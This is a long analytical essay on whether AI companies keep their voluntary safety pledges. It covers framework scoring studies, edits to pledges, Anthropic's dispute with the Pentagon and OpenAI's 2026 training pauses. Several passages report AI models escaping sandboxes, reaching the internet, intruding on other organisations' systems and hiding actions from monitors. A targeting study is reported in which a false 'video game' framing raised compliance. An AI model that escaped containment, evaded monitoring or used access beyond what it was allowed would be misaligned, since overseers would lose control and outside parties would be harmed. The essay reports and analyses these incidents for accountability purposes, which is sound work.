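OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so it made none of these arguments to him. Leike had written that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked him and said that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. They also described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. In Kahn's account of their reply, they did not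 claim that the team had received its share of compute.

OpenAI very probably never fulfilled the pledge. A company that meant to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year is unlikely to have closed the team in the first year. But outsiders could not have known anything was wrong until the team broke up, and if they had asked, OpenAI could have defended itself by pointing to the pledge's vague wording.

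### Missed dates

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a clear deadline. By signing the Seoul commitments it had agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. It published a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months. The final version did not appear until August.

The delay mattered because xAI released a major model, Grok 4, in July. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it came without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing such results. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests also exceeded capability thresholds that were in the February draft but not in the August version. The order of events doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a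 company that finishes its rules after releasing a model can see which rules would have been inconvenient.

Stelling and colleagues list six of the twenty signers of the Seoul commitments that published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. 01.AI and MiniMax had little time, having joined only in February 2025. Mistral and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These are the clearest lapses because the companies promised a public document, and anyone can see that it is missing.

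Google's delay was shorter and easier to dispute. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later, after people had begun using the model. Google said the March release was experimental. At the White House in 2023, it had promised to report what its significant new models could and could not do, but the promise set no deadline, so Google could argue that the report was not yet due. That argument is weak if a model card is meant to tell people about a model's dangers before they use it, because an experimental model can be just as dangerous as a finished one. It also lets Google postpone a safety duty by calling a model experimental.

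### Checking conduct against the White House commitments

Outsiders find individual cases partly by luck, and mostly at companies that reporters already watch. Wang and colleagues were more systematic in their peer-reviewed study. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments' wording, and searched the published documents of all 16 companies for evidence that each had done what it promised. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

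OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average was a little over half, and Apple came last with 13%. Apple signed only in July 2024, five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so it had much less time than the others to publish anything.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Eight scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Salesforce claimed credit for its rewards programme, but Wang and colleagues did not award the point because the company had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

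A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done. A company may have good reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed account could help a thief. Some signers develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can't check this promise, but much weaker evidence that companies broke it.

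The method can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Every company also reported its models' capabilities, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them.

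Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, so each company controlled the evidence against it. This was fair to the companies, but it excluded reporting such as Kahn's. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research in a period that included the Superalignment team's entire existence. Its score alone would not have shown that the team lacked the computing power OpenAI had promised.

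Journalists can fill some of these gaps by asking the companies. A year after the first seven signed, MIT Technology Review asked each what it had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information. Asking can uncover unpublished work, but readers then have to trust the company's answer.

### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed how much the companies' frameworks commit them to. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. The researchers gave more credit for a promise that a company "will" do something than for a statement that it "may".

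Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. A framework combining the best provision on each criterion from all twelve would have scored 54%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules. But falling short of 54% is harder to excuse, because at least one company had already adopted each of the provisions needed to reach it.

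The scores help explain why lapses are hard to prove. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word, no outsider can show that it failed. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to a company's own staff than to outsiders trying to hold it to account.

Strong written promises don't guarantee good conduct. xAI tied for first place, with 75%, on promising to tell the public about risks, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card the month before it published the version of its framework that the researchers scored. Promising more is also easier for companies that don't build the most dangerous models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered the leading developers. SaferAI had helped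 one such company, G42, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording as well as score it. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it might do so.

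Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. It had promised that its safety arguments "will be updated" through new tests and revised threat assessments, but now says they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It dropped the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace from its threshold for AI that accelerates research. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It removed one sentence about competitors but added a provision that lets it consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model.

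These edits are less striking than a deleted ban, and some may have had good reasons. A company might drop a numerical threshold because it had learned the number was wrong. Stelling and colleagues objected that neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell an improvement from a retreat. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it had given up its pause commitment. Their scores for Anthropic predate that change, so they overstate how firmly the company now promises to pause.

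### Grading whole companies

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than either study. Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts. They graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

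According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, whose old and new texts plainly differ. For the other three, the findings chapter relies on one reviewer's comments. The reviewer cited OpenAI's competitor clause, which does loosen the company's framework, but only under certain conditions. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the chapter gives the reviewer's verdict but doesn't compare the old and new wording. Rivals should treat those two claims as unconfirmed until they have checked the companies' own documents.

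The same caution applies to the index's account of military work. It lists Google DeepMind among companies that previously banned military applications, but Google's 2018 pledge covered weapons and abusive surveillance, not all work for armed forces. Summaries of several companies can easily omit such distinctions.

The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could give the most weight to a company's published policy and another to its record. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. The panel has also gained a member since the previous edition, and the index has gained two indicators. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may therefore be partly due to changes in the grading, especially as its score of 2.28 was only just below the C+ mark of 2.3.

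The publisher has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The indicators partly reflect these views. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still lose credit for declining to sign.

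Outsiders can also check whether a company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Mistral told Axios that the institute's overall approach penalised open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That is a reasonable complaint about grades for safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul.

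The table sets the three sets of results side by side for some of the companies. "Google" includes Google DeepMind.

| Company | Disclosed conduct on White House promises, to December 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Commitments in framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall practice, to June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
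| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

Google's results differ most between the first two columns, with Microsoft's close behind. Both companies had published a fair amount about what they were doing, but their frameworks committed them to much less. A company can score high on conduct (the first column) and low on commitment (the second), and a rival needs to know about both.

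Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column, but the three assessments are not all independent. The institute based its indicators for safety frameworks on SaferAI's, and SaferAI supplied much of the evidence, although the institute's panel decided the grades. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could have affected both results. The ranking also depends on what researchers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers companies' research and conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

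### How outsiders find edits

A company's change log is the quickest place to look for a revision, but the company decides what to put in it. In its January 2024 entry, OpenAI did not mention the military ban it had just deleted. A careful reader therefore also needs the old text for comparison.

Web archives often have the original wording of a pledge that a company has changed. They save dated copies of pages, so a reader can use a program to compare the last copy from before a change with the first from after it and mark every word that differs. Small words deserve the most attention. Google DeepMind, for example, turned a duty into an option by changing "will" to "may". However, archives save pages at irregular intervals, so they may show only that an edit happened between two dates. They can also miss documents buried deep in a company's website. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem,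 and also found that companies often retire old documents.

Specialist trackers save others from having to track every company themselves, but they can go out of date. When the Future of Life Institute published its index in July 2026, it noted that AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, both by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, had last been updated in September 2025. The institute had to add more recent safety research itself. SaferAI's ratings were current in July 2026. A rival that relies on a tracker should check when it was last updated, because a pledge listed as intact may have changed since.

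Journalists are better placed than archives to find out why a company made an edit. The Intercept noticed OpenAI's deletion within days and got a spokesperson to explain it. But reporters tend to notice changes to famous promises. An edit to the membership of an internal safety council is much less likely to make the news, even if it removes the people who could have stopped a release.

California now requires companies to do some of this tracking themselves. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. If the law had applied in 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to give reasons for any of their edits that counted as material. But a company can meet the rule with an unconvincing reason. A developer that violates its own framework can also be fined up to $1 million per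 violation, though Stelling and colleagues caution that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework promised only to keep risks "acceptable" or to act "as appropriate", a prosecutor would struggle as much as any other outsider to tell whether the developer had broken it.

### Finding what no page shows

None of these methods would have revealed how little computing power the Superalignment team received. Kahn learned of it from insiders, some of whom feared that talking would lose them their jobs, and others that it would lose them OpenAI shares they had already earned. At the time, OpenAI's departure agreements barred former staff from criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the restriction existed, and allowed it to take back their shares if they did. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never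 taken back anyone's shares and was correcting the paperwork.

A company that stops its staff from speaking can hide its lapses almost completely, so whistleblower rules matter as much to a rival as the wording of the pledge. Anthropic did well on these rules in the study by Stelling and colleagues. Version 2.2 of its policy let employees report violations anonymously, and the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies in the Future of Life Institute's index with a published whistleblower policy. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite having reasonable written rules.

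Independent auditors could detect lapses without asking employees to risk their careers. G42 promised a yearly external audit of whether it was following its framework. Anthropic promised roughly yearly third-party reviews, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Such a review could catch a missed deadline, like the late model evaluations Anthropic admitted to in 2024, but not safeguards that were installed on time and didn't work. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits.

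An audit is also of little use to a rival if the company can keep the results private. None of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since partly addressed this by letting reviewers of its Risk Reports publish criticisms, though most of those reports do not require a review.

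## Pledges that held when keeping them was costly

Companies have sometimes kept a promise when they had good reason to drop it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models without restriction, and lost its Pentagon business as a result. In 2025 it applied stronger safeguards to a model before it knew whether the model needed them. OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models in 2026 and shelved one it had planned to release. These cases are evidence that companies don't always abandon their pledges, but only to the extent that the pledges, rather than other factors, explain what the companies did.

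### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had been willing to work with the armed forces. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the Pentagon used Claude widely for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But he said that Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

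The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use" of Claude. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to agree. By Amodei's account, the department threatened to stop using Claude and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It also threatened to force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He refused the day before the deadline.

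The government carried out the first two threats. On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic complained that neither the department nor the White House had contacted it directly about the state of the talks. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, his department then ordered its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

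### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case defined a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that this did not cover a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. Popular AI (2026) stressed in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that her order still let the Pentagon choose another supplier. The Pentagon could not punish Anthropic by telling other agencies to cut ties or by barring military contractors from unrelated business with the company.

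A week after the ruling, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not entirely agree about Anthropic. The title refers to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The second law, on the security of federal purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered its motives irrelevant under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

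That reasoning could affect other companies' pledges. Training a model to keep a promise about customers makes the promise more credible, because a sales team can't then quietly waive it. But the appeals court accepted such training as a ground for excluding the supplier. Seventeen former national security officials raised this problem in a brief supporting Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to such a designation. The officials also argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion first and found the reasons afterwards.

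Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its own systems and out of its contractors' defence work. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

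### What the refusal cost, and what explains it

Anthropic's direct loss was small for a company of its size. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, and the company raised $81 billion, about 400 times as much, when it listed on the stock market in November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But Amodei had to decide in February, without knowing how far the government would go or whether a court would restrain it. The designation might have driven away every customer that also sold to the Pentagon, and that threat is a better measure of the pressure on Anthropic than what it eventually lost.

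OpenAI signed its own classified agreement within hours of the president's order against Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that its contracts set similar limits, though the terms it has released are looser on weapons. Anthropic held out even though its refusal gave business to its closest competitor and may not have stopped the military from getting what it wanted.

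Anthropic's earlier promise is probably not the whole reason it refused. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, since the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he argued that current models were too unreliable. He did not argue that Anthropic had to keep its word. A company that believed what he said would have refused even if it had never published a limit. The pledge predicted Anthropic's conduct because it matched what the company's leaders still thought.

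This also means the limit on weapons may not last. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. If Anthropic decided the technology was ready and properly supervised, it could drop the limit without contradicting his statement. His objection to mass domestic surveillance was about democratic values, so better models would not remove it.

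Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hold out. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Giving in publicly would have damaged that reputation. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. In February it had a choice, and the Pentagon had spelled out the consequences of refusing.

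### How much the limits left open

The two limits exclude only a small part of what an army might do with AI. Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". If Claude drew up a list of targets and an officer approved each one, the limit on fully autonomous weapons would not apply.

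Later tests suggested how willing Claude might be to do such work. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a study in which the evaluation firm Vals AI showed models computer-generated drone views of battlefields and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses to plain requests. In some scenes it also marked ambulances, medical staff and civilians. When the researchers falsely claimed that the exercise was a video game, the compliance rate of Sonnet 5.5, a smaller Claude model, rose from 36% to 82%.

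The researchers also used satellite photographs of Minab, in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. US missiles reportedly hit the school on 28 February, two days after Amodei's refusal, and killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren. When asked to identify military targets, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of responses, twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it. Opus 5.5's result is evidence of a dangerous weakness in Claude, but it cannot show whether Claude had any part in the strike.

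Before the strike, Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic repeated in early March that no private company should take part in operational decisions. On this view, the company is responsible for the kinds of use it permits, and the military is responsible for each attack. The position is consistent, but the two limits therefore do not protect against a strike in which a person approves the wrong target on a model's advice.

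Anthropic has since tightened its rules for customers. Its usage policy of October 2026 bars them from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control. Yet its models had become more likely to help with targeting over the previous year. Vals found that Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked a target in 6% of satellite responses, compared with 92% for Opus 5.5, and that no automated filter blocked a response. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. For now, the model itself would do little to stop a customer who ignored the new rule.

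### Stronger safeguards before certainty

When Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not tell whether the model had reached the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Anthropic followed this rule and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

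In this case, the pledge explains much of what Anthropic did. Without the rule, the company could have cited its uncertainty as a reason to wait for better evidence, which even its later laboratory trial did not provide.

Keeping this promise was much less difficult than keeping the pause commitment might have been. The safeguards took computing power and staff time, but Anthropic had them ready and could release the model with them. It had also narrowed its security standard that month. The case shows that a company will follow an inconvenient rule it has prepared for.

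### OpenAI's pauses and its withheld model

OpenAI showed more visible restraint in 2026, but its Preparedness Framework explains less of it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

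The framework's rule on halting development applied only at the "Critical" level, and OpenAI did not confirm until September that Astra had reached it. The rule's wording did not require a halt before then, though a careful company would hardly have waited for the formal decision. The break-in at Hugging Face more likely explains the timing.

The limits on Astra's release fit the framework better. When OpenAI launched the model in September, it reserved the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios. OpenAI had promised not to deploy a model this dangerous without sufficient safeguards, and restricting who can use it is one safeguard. But the framework does not specify how small the group must be, so OpenAI had much freedom to choose what to sell and to whom.

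The second training pause followed another incident, in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October.

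The framework could have required this pause as well, because OpenAI is supposed to have safeguards while it develops a "Critical" model, and an escape suggests that those safeguards failed. But that would apply only if the model was at the "Critical" level, and OpenAI linked the pause to the incident, not to a threshold.

During the pause, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. None of the framework's capability thresholds directly covers a model that exceeds its instructions. In 2025, OpenAI had moved two related dangers, acting alone for long periods and resisting shutdown, to its list of research topics. Its staff therefore seem to have stopped the release for a reason outside the company's formal thresholds.

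| Step | Main reported reason | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause in August | A model broke into Hugging Face, and Astra was nearing "Critical" | Not yet, on its wording |
| Restricted cyber access in September | Astra had reached "Critical" | It required sufficient safeguards, but not this particular one |
| Training pause in September | A research model reached the internet | Possibly, if that model was at "Critical" |
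| Halt to GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Probably not on that ground alone |

OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had intruded on other organisations' systems, and it later informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. Further incidents could have brought lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. These pressures may make a company more careful than its pledges require, but they can weaken as news coverage declines.

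Keeping the pledge hurt OpenAI, but only to a limited extent. OpenAI complained of a competitive disadvantage, but the second pause lasted only 11 days. By late November, thezvi's *AI #196* was covering OpenAI's release of Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, so customers waited less than two months for a newer model than the one OpenAI had shelved.

Outsiders could not follow the pause closely enough to act on it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. A competitor that had slowed down because OpenAI had stopped would have held back alone for those three weeks. It also could not be sure that the underlying problems were gone. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found that agents could use one flaw to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.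 OpenAI told them that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

### Held and reversed pledges compared

The table compares these cases with the main reversals. The cost is what the company would have had to bear to keep its promise.

| Pledge | How specific | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders see a breach? | Would a competitor gain? |
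|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Held:** Anthropic's two military limits | Fairly specific | Exclusion from Pentagon work | Only partly, since military use is secret | Yes, OpenAI did |
| **Held:** Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 | Specific | Computing power and staff time | Partly | A little |
| **Held:** OpenAI's promise of safeguards for dangerous models | Vague on what is sufficient | Restricted sales and possible delays | Partly | Yes |
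| **Reversed:** OpenAI's military ban | Specific | All military business | Only partly | Yes |
| **Reversed:** Google's weapons pledge | Fairly specific | Some military business | Only partly | Yes, Palantir took over Project Maven |
| **Reversed:** Anthropic's pause commitment | Clear on stopping, vague on higher safeguards | Possibly years of delay | Partly | Yes |
| **Lapsed:** OpenAI's fifth of its computing power | Amount clear, schedule and scope unclear | A large share of a scarce resource | Hardly at all | Probably |

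Specific wording did not ensure that a company kept its pledge. OpenAI deleted its military ban but has, as far as outsiders can tell, kept its vaguer promise of sufficient safeguards. Clear wording did more to help people notice reversals than to prevent them. Competition does not distinguish kept pledges from broken ones either, since Anthropic kept its military limits even though OpenAI was ready to replace it.

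The size and duration of the sacrifice seem to matter more. Anthropic's limits ruled out two uses and left it free to sell the military almost everything else, while OpenAI's old ban ruled out the whole military market. Anthropic could install its 2025 safeguards and carry on, whereas its pause commitment might have stopped it for years while others overtook it. The Pentagon case complicates this pattern, because when Anthropic refused, nobody could say how large the penalties might become.

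Visibility helps pledges hold because companies can't quietly abandon them. Hegseth's ultimatum made the dispute public, so Anthropic could not have given in quietly. By contrast, no customer forced OpenAI to defend its military ban before it deleted the wording, and nobody outside the company could see how little computing power the Superalignment team received.

Staff support helps a company keep its pledges but is far from decisive. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and management agreed with them. Google's employees failed to stop its classified deal in 2026, which management wanted. Employees have also begun to ask for restraint across the industry. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, covers a letter that calls for the means to slow AI development and was signed by Amodei and several other Anthropic founders. Staff may find it easiest to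 sign when their leaders already agree with them, so the letter is weak evidence of what they could achieve against their leaders' wishes.

Seven cases are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not a random sample, because reporters cover dramatic refusals and reversals more than ordinary promises that companies keep. The pledges that held are also recent. Anthropic's military limits have survived about nine months of open conflict, less time than OpenAI's ban may have lasted before OpenAI removed it.

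### The newest promises

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access like that of employees, without waiting for other companies to do the same. This could let outsiders see more of what happens inside the company. It was the first step in the plan Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment.

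By November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This is the company's own account, and it is too early to judge what the evaluators can do. A review by METR gives some idea, though it began well before the September pledge and was not part of it, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

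METR's reviewers were free to disagree with Anthropic in public. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside reader of the company's report could not have reached that judgement with the same confidence.

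Anthropic still controlled what the public could check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and its main conclusions about risk. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to hide a research method, but it means a competitor has to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it.

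Anthropic has also slowed down once without having pledged to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was for work on alignment and on the security of the model's weights, and was not a response to any incident. This was nine months after Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause, so a weaker pledge has not always meant less restraint.

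Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. But Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, and the critic accepted that this made some delay likely. He was equally doubtful about a new rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. An embedded evaluator could check both promises if Anthropic lets the evaluator publish its findings.

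The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends similar ideas to more of the industry. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Amodei mentioned the accord alongside Anthropic's evaluators, but Anthropic had promised the evaluators more than two weeks before it signed the accord. They are evidence that Anthropic has started to keep its own pledge, but they don't show whether the accord has changed what any signer does. A better early test would be whether the six companies name their external auditors and publish what they have asked the auditors to examine.

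## What a rival can infer from a reversal

When a company reverses a pledge, a rival learns something about how the company may treat its next one. How much the rival learns depends on how much pressure the company faced and what it lost by reversing. The rival then has to decide whether to hold back itself, and how early it would hear of another reversal can matter as much to that decision as how likely one is.

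### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites Crawford and Sobel's founding result that two parties can communicate more precisely when their interests are closer. Two AI companies that both fear losing control of a model have some reason to be frank about the danger. But if they also compete for customers, each has a reason to overstate its caution, because this may persuade the other to slow down.

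A costly signal is more convincing because a party without the right intentions would lose too much by sending it. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a state's leader to send one. Leaders sink costs when they pay for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise and their own citizens would punish them for abandoning it. Leaders bear sunk costs whatever they do next, but they bear these "audience costs" only if they back down.

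In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts, and he left open the question of why.

A public pledge is meant to bind a company, and the reversals suggest that these pledges did so only weakly. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026 and raised $81 billion on the stock market nine months later. It might have raised more if it had kept the commitment, but investors plainly did not shun it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds a similar weakness in promises between states. It asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and doubts that American voters would punish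 a leader for breaking such a promise, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Shareholders have much the same reason to forgive a company for breaking a promise that its competitors were relying on.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It describes four kinds:

- tying hands, for example by publicly committing to test and evaluate models;
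- sunk costs, such as a large investment in testing facilities;
- instalment costs, which the sender keeps paying in the future, such as continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can recover over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Instalment costs are especially useful to a rival that can observe them, because a company that changes its mind stops paying them. OpenAI's monitoring of its models, which takes about a fifth more computing power, is one such cost. But outsiders can't see whether the monitoring is running, so it reassures them much less than it could.

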